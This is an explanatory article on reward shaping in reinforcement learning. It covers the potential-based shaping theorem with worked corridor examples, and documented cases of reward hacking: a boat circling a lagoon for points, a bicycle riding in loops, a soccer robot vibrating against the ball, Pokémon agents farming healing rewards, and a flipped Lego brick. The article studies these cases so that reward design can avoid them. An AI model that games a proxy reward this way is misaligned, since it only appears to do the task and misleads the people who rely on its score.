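# Reward shaping and progress signals: when a learned reward stops tracking the real goal

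## Rewards, goals and progress signals

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a learning problem so that a program gets feedback before it has finished its task. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever raised the number. In many useful tasks, the only score that really matters comes at the end, so designers also score the steps in between, using either their own formula or a second model that has learned to judge how far along the task is. Training then makes the program better at collecting the intermediate score, which usually, but not always, also gets the task done.

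### The vocabulary, with a plug

A robot arm must pick up a plug, align it with a socket and push it in. The program controlling the arm is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the gripper, plug and socket are and whether the gripper is holding anything. An *action* is one small movement, and the *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Learning means changing the policy. After each action the agent receives a number called the *reward*, and one attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. *Event2Reward* (2026) sets a real robot a version of this task that starts with the plug already in the gripper. Each episode there lasts at most 190 steps, and a human operator decides whether the plug is fully seated.

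Training pushes the policy towards a high *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards weighted less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a small change in it can greatly change how much distant rewards count. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) set γ to 0.95 for a simulated version of the plug task, in which a robot has 200 steps to pick up a charger and insert it. A reward 100 steps away then counts for 0.6% of its full value. Ma, Meng and colleagues (*InsertAnything*, 2026) used 0.995 to train a simulated arm to insert pegs, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 61%.

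The *true objective* is what the designer wants, such as a plug properly seated with nothing broken. The agent trains on a *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for the true objective and that a program, person or model can produce.

### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

The simplest proxy is a *sparse reward*, which is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. It requires a *success test* to determine whether the task has succeeded. That test may be a person's judgment, like that of the operator above, or a few lines of code. For example, the simulator that Lee and colleagues used counts the charger as inserted when it is within 5 mm and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its final position.

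Suppose an untrained policy gets the plug into the socket once in a hundred attempts. A common kind of learning algorithm collects a batch of attempts and shifts the policy towards those that scored above the rest. In a batch of eight independent attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. When that happens, every attempt scores zero, and the scores do not distinguish an attempt that dropped the plug on the floor from one that jammed it against the rim of the socket. Even batches of 64 contain no successes about half the time. A success is not very informative either, because a single 1 after 190 movements does not identify which of them mattered.

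How much a sparse reward hurts training depends on how often the policy already succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video-generating models on puzzles for 1,000 steps with a sparse reward. Success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%, while success on FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting dots with paths, barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.5%.

A *dense reward* gives the agent feedback at many steps of a task. Across 12 simulated tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.17 with sparse rewards and 0.74 with dense rewards written by the tasks' developers. But sparse rewards don't always lead to worse final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to bring a crystal to a target orientation. One version received graded feedback on its movements, while the other received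 only a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 on arrival. The second version learned more slowly but reached the same final performance. Many recent robot-learning systems still rely on outcome rewards alone, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026). That is a reasonable choice if the starting policy already succeeds fairly often.

A *shaping reward* is a dense reward added to guide learning before the task is complete. It ranks the failures, so the attempt that reached the rim scores above the one that dropped the plug, and the next round of learning has something to build on. *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026) gives a current example from robot insertion. At each step the robot receives the change in its estimated progress, called a *raw progress difference*, plus 100 once if the insertion succeeds. Moving from 0.30 to 0.35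 earns 0.05, slipping back loses the same amount, and standing still earns nothing. The alternative is a *level reward*, which gives the robot its current progress as a reward at every step, so a robot that stays at 0.35 collects 0.35 each time.

### Where progress signals come from

The oldest source of reward is a formula written by a person. *ConCent* (2026) describes a typical one for pushing a block into a hole. One term rewards horizontal closeness to the centre of the hole, with a component that works over roughly 100 mm and a finer one over 10 mm. A second term rewards depth, and a third rewards success. For each new task, the designer has to supply the position of the hole, the height of the seated block, the size and scale of every term, and the threshold for success. A simulator provides all the positions, but on a real robot they are often noisy or missing, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues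 point out in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026).

A model can also learn the signal from people. Annotators score recordings, mark where one stage of the task ends, say which of two attempts went better, or draw a curve of progress over time. Demonstrations require less annotation, because a model can learn that later moments in a successful recording are nearer the goal. This assumes that progress increases steadily with time. Ten seconds of careful alignment may produce no progress until the last instant, but training labels based on time will rise steadily throughout.

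The third source is a pretrained model, meaning a model already trained on large amounts of general data. Some methods show a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) a picture of the scene, ask whether the task is complete, and use the probability it assigns to the answer "true" as the reward. This requires no labels for the new task. Zhang and colleagues treat such a score as a rough prior about what the picture means, not as a calibrated measure of progress. The characteristic danger of progress models that judge from images, according to *RARM* (2026), is that they can give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong. For example, a plug's prongs may line up with the socket from the camera's side but miss it by a centimetre in depth.

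These sources can be combined. Lee and colleagues have a pretrained model, GPT-5, write the reward as ordinary code, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as any hand-written formula. *Learning to Absorb Corrections* tunes its progress model on success labels from another pretrained model.

### Three ways progress and outcome part

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy reward while failing the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave an early account of objectives being "gamed" by solutions that satisfy them literally but miss the designer's intent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. If a robot never inserted the plug before training and hovers beside the socket afterwards,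 its true return has not fallen, so this is not reward hacking by that test. It is reward hacking under the looser definition above, which most reports from practice use.

The related terminology is untidy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimization among the related terms, and traces them all to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes gaming, where the agent exploits a badly specified reward, from tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A robot that gets a better score by knocking the camera askew is tampering. The problems with progress rewards are mostly problems of gaming, and they take three forms.

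**An agent can earn reward by repeating the same progress.** If the designer rewards each new grasp of the plug, a robot can collect more reward by repeatedly picking it up and putting it down. The best-known case is a boat-racing game, Coast Runners, in which the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The policy that earned the most reward was to go round in circles and hit the same blocks (Google DeepMind, 2020).

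**Staying at a high level of progress.** In a recorded attempt with the simulated charger that Lee and colleagues print, the robot has grasped the charger by step 8 and brought it to the socket by about step 14. It then holds the charger there, nearly perfectly aligned, until time runs out. The logged rewards for grasp, height, position and angle total roughly 2.7 per step, while the bonus for insertion is 10. With γ at 0.95, receiving 2.7 at every step indefinitely is worth about 53. So if insertion ends the episode and stops these rewards, hovering is the better policy under this reward. If the episode continues and the bonus repeats at every step the plug stays in, insertion is far better and the robot has failed to discover it. The behaviour looks identical in both cases, but the first calls for a different reward, while more exploration might fix the second.

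GPT-5 reviewed the video frames and logs from one attempt and attributed the problem to a "high-reward plateau" near the socket. This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from one model and covers only one attempt. GPT-5's revised reward included a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre, and the full method was the only one of the four compared that solved the task.

Rewarding only changes in progress gives a hovering robot nothing, but it does not fully remove the incentive to stall. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows algebraically that, when later rewards are discounted, a raw progress difference still favours reaching a high level quickly and stagnating there. This conclusion is too broad, since a robot that can simply push on gains a little more reward by doing so, but it holds where finishing requires a step back. Suppose a plug has jammed at progress 0.9, and the robot must retreat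 to 0.6 to realign it before reaching 1.0. Retreating loses 0.3 now and gains 0.4 later. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the later gain is worth less than 0.3 if it comes six or more steps after the loss, so without a large enough bonus for success the robot gets more reward by leaving the plug jammed. Potential-based shaping removes this particular distortion by multiplying the later progress value by γ before subtracting the earlier one.

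**A progress measure can itself reward stopping close to the goal without reaching it.** Ma and colleagues rewarded a simulated arm for reducing the straight-line distance between points on a hexagonal peg and their places in the finished assembly. The peg had to fit into a hole with 0.1 mm of clearance. When the policy could not get the peg in, it put the peg down beside the hole, at nearly the right height. This reduced the distance and so raised the reward, but the final success rate over three training runs was 0%. With a reward that gave credit for downward movement mainly when the peg was already aligned, the success rate was 70.8%.

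In the same experiment, the arm reached 45.9% with the same distance reward when the researchers first trained it on a target raised by 20 mm and then on the real one. The arm could therefore still learn insertion with the flawed reward. Training directly on the real target tended to get it stuck, and starting with an easier target partly avoided this problem.

### A wrong shaping reward and a wrong success test

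In all three forms, the fault lies in the shaping reward, and the success test can be sound. Neither the hovering charger nor the peg beside the hole ever passed that test. Comparing the reward curve with the success rate shows the fault.

A wrong success test is harder to notice because the success rate looks fine. Lee and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to push a package to a destination with both hands. The test checks only whether the package ends up within 0.1 m of the destination. Early in their process, the humanoid passed every time by leaning its torso against the box, but it scored 0.30 out of 1 when a separate model rated the videos against the instructions. A humanoid trained with a rival method's reward threw the package. Removing the shaping reward would not help, since a purely sparse reward based on the same test would still reward the throw in full.

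Some published examples are hard to classify as either a wrong success test or a wrong shaping reward. Google DeepMind's post *Specification gaming* illustrates a badly specified outcome with a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the robot flipped the brick over. According to a correction in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, this was a fixed shaping reward for grasping the brick with its bottom face above 3 cm, so this famous example was at least partly a case of a wrong shaping reward.

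### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on progress rewards, and they support different conclusions. Case reports prove that a failure can happen and often show how, but they can't show how often, because people collect them for being striking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a recent collection, concludes from its anecdotes that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation", which is sensible advice but not a measured failure rate. Theorems establish what must happen under stated conditions, but not whether a given robot or language model meets them. Controlled experiments that change only the reward can show that it caused a difference for the tasks and algorithms tried. Audits of existing rewards show how common a flaw is among the rewards examined, whether or not it did any harm in training. Tests of learned progress estimates on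 recorded attempts measure whether a model puts moments in the right order or gives them the right values. They don't show what happens when a policy trains against those estimates and reaches states that the recordings never contained. Training runs on robots and language models do show this, and they come closest to being conclusive, provided that the success test is independent of the reward. Even then, Zhang and colleagues caution, a policy may improve because of its exploration, its architecture or the way episodes reset, so a better policy doesn't prove that the reward measured progress faithfully.

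## Reported failures in games and control tasks

The best-known failures of hand-written progress rewards come from simulated vehicles, robots and video games, where a researcher can replay an attempt and see how the agent earned its score. In most of them, the agent was rewarded repeatedly for the same progress.

### Loops that pay

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Balancing needed no shaping. Randløv (1998), in the Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, describes an agent that could turn the handlebars and lean, and whose only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one training run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. After about 500 falls, the average agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.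 A penalty for falling is useful from the first attempt because every early ride ends in a fall, some later than others, whereas a beginner that never reaches a distant goal gets no such feedback from it.

Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent riding a bicycle for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and it rode in circles. Suppose it earned one point for every metre nearer to the goal and lost nothing for every metre further away. On a circle 40 metres across, far from the goal, it would ride about 40 metres nearer and then 40 metres back, earning about 40 points a lap. An equal penalty for moving away would bring the total for each lap to zero. A steady circle is also physically stable for a bicycle, so circling carried little risk of a fall.

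A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that a shaping reward of the right form prevents all such loops. One of the known "bugs" behind their work is a soccer robot whose designers wanted it to score goals and added a reward for touching the ball. According to Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. Parr gives no reward values, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, each touch gives 0.02, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Touching the ball at every step forever is then worth 2, twice as much as scoring immediately. If each touch gives 0.002 instead, endless touching is worth only 0.2, but the reward meant to draw an untrained robot to the ball is also ten times smaller.

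In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei report a failure in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. They used the game's own score as the reward, whereas the designers of the bicycle and soccer robot tasks had added rewards to the real goal. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would reflect a finished race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

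This agent scored better than humans, so only someone watching the boat would have seen the fault. *Specification gaming*, the Google DeepMind post, treats the targets as a shaping reward, but removing the points for targets would not fix the problem because there was no separate reward for finishing. Clark and Amodei suggest learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate attempts, or inferring a reward from many similar games, but they do not report testing any of these methods.

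### Paying for health in Pokémon Red

The bicycle's one-sided payment turned up again 27 years later, in a much more complicated reward. Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player walks through towns, forests and caves with up to six creatures that fight other creatures. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent that could get through roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of Cerulean City. This takes tens of thousands of button presses, so they added together four rewards. The agent received 2 points for each event, such as an important battle or a step in the story, and 0.005 for each map square it had not yet visited in the episode. It also received a reward for its creatures' levels and one for healing them:

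healing reward = 2.5 × the sum, over the creatures, of (health after − health before) / maximum health

The agent receives this reward whenever health rises. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full health earns about 2.5, more than the reward for an event, and there is no penalty for losing the health again.

Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to exploit the healing reward. In a cave on the way to Cerulean City, they fought wild Zubats. Bulbasaur and Zubat both have moves that drain health from the opponent, so the fight can go on almost for ever, with frequent healing rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent would go to a Pokémon Center, which heals creatures, and collect another reward. These agents healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for the standard agent, which started with Squirtle, and none of them reached Cerulean City. In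 some runs with other set-ups, the agent stayed near its home town, fought wild creatures and returned to the player's mother to heal.

Pleines and colleagues then removed the healing reward and trained again. The table gives average success rates over five training runs with and without the healing reward.

| Starting creature | Beat the first gym leader | Reached Cerulean City | Beat the second gym leader |
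|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 99% → 99% | 85% → 91% | 27% → 7% |
| Charmander | 69% → 94% | 53% → 88% | 2% → 0% |
| Bulbasaur | 95% → 97% | 0% → 26% | 0% → 0% |

The runs varied a lot, so the smaller differences mean little. But the agents that had exploited the healing reward got much further without it, while the standard agent did worse late in the game. The reward had also taught the standard agent to visit Pokémon Centers, which is useful because a player whose creatures all faint restarts at the last Center visited, or at home if there was none. Without the reward, the agent's visits fell from 19 per episode to almost zero. It lost all its creatures nearly ten times per episode and had to walk back from its home town. A penalty for lost health might have preserved the visits and stopped the exploit, but Pleines and colleagues don't report testing one.

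Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents trained on this game still often get stuck repeating actions, opening menus needlessly or wandering aimlessly. They combined a dense reward with separate mechanisms to prevent loops and menu spam. Their tasks are also much shorter, ending with the first battle against the player's rival.

### Three faults in one stacking task

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward for stacked bricks alone, training on the full task failed. The reward that worked pays at every step according to the stage reached:

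- up to 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick;
- 0.25 for lifting it, rising to 0.5 as the brick nears its place;
- 1 while the bricks are stacked.

When the researchers left out the smooth terms that reward getting closer, the arm learned to grasp but not to stack.

The paper lists several failures from the design of these terms in one sentence and shows them in a video. Sometimes the arm held the brick and did not stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. This is a case of staying at a high level of progress. Under the published values, though, holding the brick is not the best policy. An arm that stacks the brick with 100 steps left collects about 100 points, while one that keeps holding it collects between 25 and 50. But the reward dips briefly after the brick leaves the fingers and before it counts as stacked. An agent that tries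 small variations on its current behavior can meet this dip many times before it reaches the larger reward. The reward was still changing when this happened, so holding may have been the best policy under some earlier version.

The flipped brick in DeepMind's post also comes from this task. Popov and colleagues say that raising the brick 3 cm above the table "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick", but they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. They describe a fault in the grasping reward and list stacking as a separate term, which supports the correction to DeepMind's version. The progress measure itself was wrong, as it was for the peg that the arm put down beside its hole.

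In another failure, the arm earned the rewards for reaching and grasping with a grip unsuitable for stacking. This is harder to catch with better measurement, because the arm had actually grasped the brick. All grasps earned the same reward, although some left the arm badly placed for the next stage.

Popov and colleagues don't say how they repaired each fault, but their trained policies eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. They also trained policies without any shaping reward by starting each practice attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so that some attempts began close to success. With a reward for stacked bricks alone, every training run produced a robust policy within a million steps. This method requires an existing controller that works, or a person who can demonstrate the task.

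### When one reward crowds out the others

Pleines and colleagues also varied the reward for exploring the map, and their result doesn't fit neatly into any of the three forms. The agent receives this reward only once per square in each episode, so it can't collect more by revisiting squares. Without the reward, the agent visited 35 squares on average and achieved none of the tracked milestones. With ten times the standard reward, it beat the first gym leader in only 4% of evaluation episodes, compared with 99% for the standard agent.

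Under the standard exploration reward, 400 new squares are worth as much as one event. The larger reward cuts this to 40, and an agent can often walk that far in fewer button presses than a battle needs. Agents trained with the larger reward avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking, but they made less progress through the game and visited fewer squares than the standard agent (3,284 against 4,275). They probably explored less because an episode starts with 10,240 steps and each completed event adds 2,048 more, so an agent that avoids events has less time to explore.

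The reward for higher levels seems to have had very little effect. Agents trained without it achieved 4.6 of the 7 milestones on average, compared with 4.2 for the standard agent, and their strongest creature reached almost exactly the same level. The difference in milestones is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is not good evidence that removing the reward helped.

Discounting caused another odd behavior. When the agent could choose its first creature, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader. Charmander stands one step closer than Squirtle, and the agent receives a reward as soon as it chooses. With γ at 0.997, delaying a 2-point reward by one step reduces its value by 0.006. The 2 points for beating the gym leader come more than 3,000 steps later, so they are worth less than 0.0003 when the agent chooses. Under this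 discount factor, the agent was right to give up an advantage in the later battle to save one button press.

### A success without a guarantee

Hand-written shaping rewards can also work very well. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The researchers wanted to maximise the chance of beating professional players, but they trained the system on a reward that also counted things like deaths and resources collected. They wrote this reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. No theorem guaranteed that the policy with the highest reward would also be the most likely to win.

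In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Many of those opponents gave up early, but it still won 99.0% of the games that weren't abandoned. The games had some restrictions, such as a pool of 17 characters instead of 117. The researchers trained a second system from scratch in the final version of their set-up, and it beat the first in more than 98% of games, so the original result wasn't due to a lucky training run.

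Berner and colleagues say that the extra rewards were important for success, and the length of the game helps explain why. A match takes about 20,000 steps. With the discount factor γ at 0.9993, a value they used for part of the training, a reward for winning is discounted at the start of the match to less than a millionth of its full value, so for most of the game the agent has to learn from rewards that come sooner.

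This reward may have avoided producing an agent that collected resources forever partly because the system trained by playing against copies of itself, and the researchers subtracted the opposing team's reward from its own. If both teams just collect resources at the same rate, neither gains anything. A team that ignores the opponent's attack also loses its base, which ends the game, whereas nothing in the lagoon interrupted the boat's circles. Resources also make a team stronger, while hitting the same three targets brings a boat no closer to the finish line. These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from one successful project which of them mattered.

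Berner and colleagues think that the shaping reward probably influenced how the system played. Early in training, the system favoured large group fights over building up resources, and it could not recover if its opponents avoided those fights and got ahead. As training went on, it learned to gather resources when it was behind.

### How cases get into collections

By 2020, Google DeepMind researchers had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, drawing on existing lists and contributions from other researchers. Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody recorded how many rewards people had tried.

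Such a list can leave out much of what was reported, as the stacking arm shows. Popov and colleagues reported three failures in one sentence: a flipped brick, an arm that didn't let go, and an unsuitable grip. DeepMind's post opens with the flipped brick but doesn't mention the other two. Those are probably more useful to someone designing a reward for a robot, but they are less amusing to watch, and an agent that explores too much and rarely beats the first gym leader is even less so.

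Many of the examples have nothing to do with progress rewards. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which DeepMind's researchers attribute to a simulator bug. Other examples appear in several lists, so adding up the lists would count them more than once. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, has an entry for the boat race that cites the original OpenAI post. The entry is labelled "post-deployment", although the agent was part of a research experiment.

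Details also change as people retell the stories, so anyone who wants to learn from these cases has to check what the reward actually was. Parr's slides include a bicycle that rides in circles, but its reward is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal might make it fall and lose that reward. A penalty for heading away from the goal would fix the bicycle in the 1998 paper, but in Parr's version the agent would still be rewarded for staying upright for as long as it kept riding.

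Pleines and colleagues come closest to measuring how often this failure occurs, because they trained each version of their agent five times and reported every result. Agents that started with Bulbasaur usually exploited the healing reward. In three other set-ups, at least one of the five agents settled into fighting near the home town and healing at the mother's house, while the standard agent typically avoided the exploit. All of these agents trained on the same healing reward, but whether they exploited it depended on factors such as their starting creature, so there is no single failure rate even for one reward in one game.

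## What the potential-based shaping theorem proves

The rewards for the bicycle and for healing in Pokémon Red both gave credit for gains but no penalty for losses. Designers want to rule out such faults before training starts. In 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that only one family of shaping rewards is guaranteed to do this for every task.

To build one, the designer attaches a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

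F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. The potential usually estimates how near the goal a state is, but the proof doesn't require this. Random numbers would be just as safe, though much less useful.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem. Ng and colleagues' version has finite sets of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor γ, and a reward R. Shaping replaces R with R + F and changes nothing else. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

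The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if F has the form above, R + F and R have exactly the same optimal policies.
- Necessity: if no choice of potential produces F, there is some task in which adding F makes a worse policy come out best.

The γ in the formula must be the agent's own discount factor, and Φ must depend only on the state and stay fixed during training. If there is no discounting (γ = 1), every policy must also be certain to reach an end state eventually, after which there are no more rewards. In any task that ends, the potential of the end state must be zero.

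According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes from 2025, Porteus published a result similar to the first half of the theorem in 1975, under the name "transformation method". Ng and colleagues, who are usually cited for the first half, proved it again and added the second.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

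[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The +γ²Φ(s₂) in the second bracket cancels against the third, and so on down the line. After n steps only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, because γⁿ does and the potential is bounded over a finite set of states. If the attempt ends in a state with zero potential, the first term is zero. Either way, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it doesn't choose its starting state.

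*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential-based shaping to potential energy in physics. A hiker who returns to the car park has gained no net height, whatever the route.

The same argument works from any state, so it also settles which action is best. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Adding the shaping rewards changes it to

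Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the values of all actions available in a state drop by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the cancellation happens in every attempt and so also in the average.

Ng and colleagues reach the same result by a different route. The best possible action values, written Q*, satisfy an equation named after Richard Bellman, where E is the average over possible next states:

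Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The shaping reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ must give the optimal action values for that task.

The identity holds for every policy, so shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies. For example, a policy whose return is 0.05 below the best without shaping is also 0.05 below the best with shaping.

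### A corridor with three squares

A corridor has three squares, A, B and C, followed by a goal. The agent starts at A and moves one square forward or back at each step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The potential is the fraction of the corridor already covered, which is 0 at A, 1/3 at B and 2/3 at C. At the goal, the potential is set to 0 because the episode ends there.

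| Step | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1/3 − 0 = 0.300 | 0.300 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.267 | 0.240 |
| C to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 2/3 = −0.667 | −0.540 |

The last column sums to −Φ(A), which is zero here. The reward for success arrives at the third step and is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 after discounting, so walking to the goal returns 0.81 with or without shaping.

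An agent that walks from A to B and back earns 0.3 on the way there and 0.9 × 0 − 1/3 = −0.333 on the way back, which discounts to −0.3. The discounted rewards cancel, so an agent that repeats the loop forever has a return of zero.

Shaping also leaves the choice between actions unchanged. At B, without shaping, going forward is worth 0.9 and going back is worth 0.729, because the agent then needs three more steps to finish. Shaping subtracts 1/3 from both values, giving 0.567 and 0.396, so going forward is still better by 0.171.

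Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the stronger claim, sometimes made, that loops earn no shaping reward at all. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal: −3, −2, −1 and 0. The loop from A to B and back now earns 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57. But shaping adds exactly 3 to every full attempt from A, whether or not the agent loops. An agent that goes straight to the goal receives 3 on the way. An agent that loops once before heading to the goal receives 0.57 from the loop and 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 afterward, which also totals 3. Looping adds nothing to the total, and it delays both the rest of the shaping reward and the reward for success. Someone who saw only the first few steps of the reward log could easily mistake the loop's positive reward for an exploit.

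### Dropping the negative rewards

In the table, the agent receives its largest penalty when it succeeds. This looks perverse, so a designer might be tempted to set only the negative shaping rewards to zero.

Walking to the goal then returns 0.3 + 0.24 + 0.81 = 1.35. Looping between A and B pays 0.3 at every other step and costs nothing on the way back, so for ever it returns

0.3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.58

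Circling gives more reward than reaching the goal, even for an agent standing on C, one step from a reward of 1, because going back to loop between A and B is worth 1.28. This is a small version of the fault in the bicycle example, and it appears even though the potential still exactly measures how much of the corridor lies behind the agent.

### How any other form can mislead

Proving necessity means showing that every shaping reward outside the potential-based family leads to the wrong policy in at least one task. The proof constructs such a task from the way the reward departs from the potential-based form. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the theorem to games with several players. Its construction, which follows that of Ng and colleagues, needs only three states, even when there is one player.

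From Start, the agent can go directly to End or take a detour through Middle. Nothing more happens at End. Let Δ be the extra shaping reward for the detour:

Δ = F(Start, Middle) + γF(Middle, End) − F(Start, End)

If F is potential-based and End has potential zero, Δ is zero, because both routes begin and end in the same places. Conversely, if Δ is zero for every choice of Start and Middle, then −F(s, End) is a potential that produces F. So any shaping reward that is not potential-based has a nonzero Δ for some choice of Start and Middle.

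Suppose the task's own reward is Δ/2 for going directly and zero for everything else. If F gives 0.2 for entering Middle and nothing otherwise, Δ is 0.2, so the direct route has a true reward of 0.1 and is best. With shaping, the detour has the higher total, 0.2 against 0.1. If Δ is negative, the direct route carries a small true penalty, but the agent takes it because shaping gives the detour a lower total.

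This proves that each such reward is harmful in some task, but the designer's own task may be nothing like that one. In the corridor, multiplying the clipped rewards by 0.75 makes finishing worth 1.215 and looping worth 1.184, so the reward is harmless there even though it still isn't potential-based. But the designer needed to know the length of the corridor, the discount factor and the value of success to work that out. Someone shaping a reward for a robot rarely has the equivalent information.

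The original proof also assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the world works, so any state might lead directly to any other. Real designers know more. Someone programming an agent to cross a grid may not know where the walls are, but knows that the agent can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues proved that under many kinds of partial knowledge, including this one, potential-based shaping is still the only additive form that is always safe. Their proof requires that wherever a state has two possible successors, the designer can't rule out that the agent's choice of action decides between them. It also requires the shaping reward to be safe for every task reward, so a designer who already knows the task reward may have other options.

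Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes read the necessity half as requiring all useful shaping to be potential-based, and lists several alternatives. One, from Forbes and colleagues, gives a bonus of almost any kind and then deducts all of it before the episode ends, with the deduction increased to offset discounting. This method falls outside the potential-based family because the later deductions depend on the history of the episode as well as the current move. It preserves the optimal policies if it deducts every bonus in full and never deducts a bonus before giving it.

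### The best potential is the value function

Every potential is safe, but some help far more than others. Ng and colleagues point to an ideal one, the *optimal value function* V*(s), which is the expected return from state s under the best policy. In the corridor, V* is 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C.

With V* as the potential, each step forward earns a total of zero, including the last, where the reward of 1 cancels the charge of 1. Going back from B to A earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and going back from C to B earns −0.19. The agent no longer has to plan ahead, because the right action is the one with no penalty. The penalty for any other action equals the return lost by taking it. This quantity is called the *advantage*, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that choosing V* as the potential amounts to using the optimal advantage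 as the reward. Parr points out that value iteration, which computes values by repeated sweeps over all the states, then finishes in one sweep, because it starts from zero and the correct values are zero everywhere.

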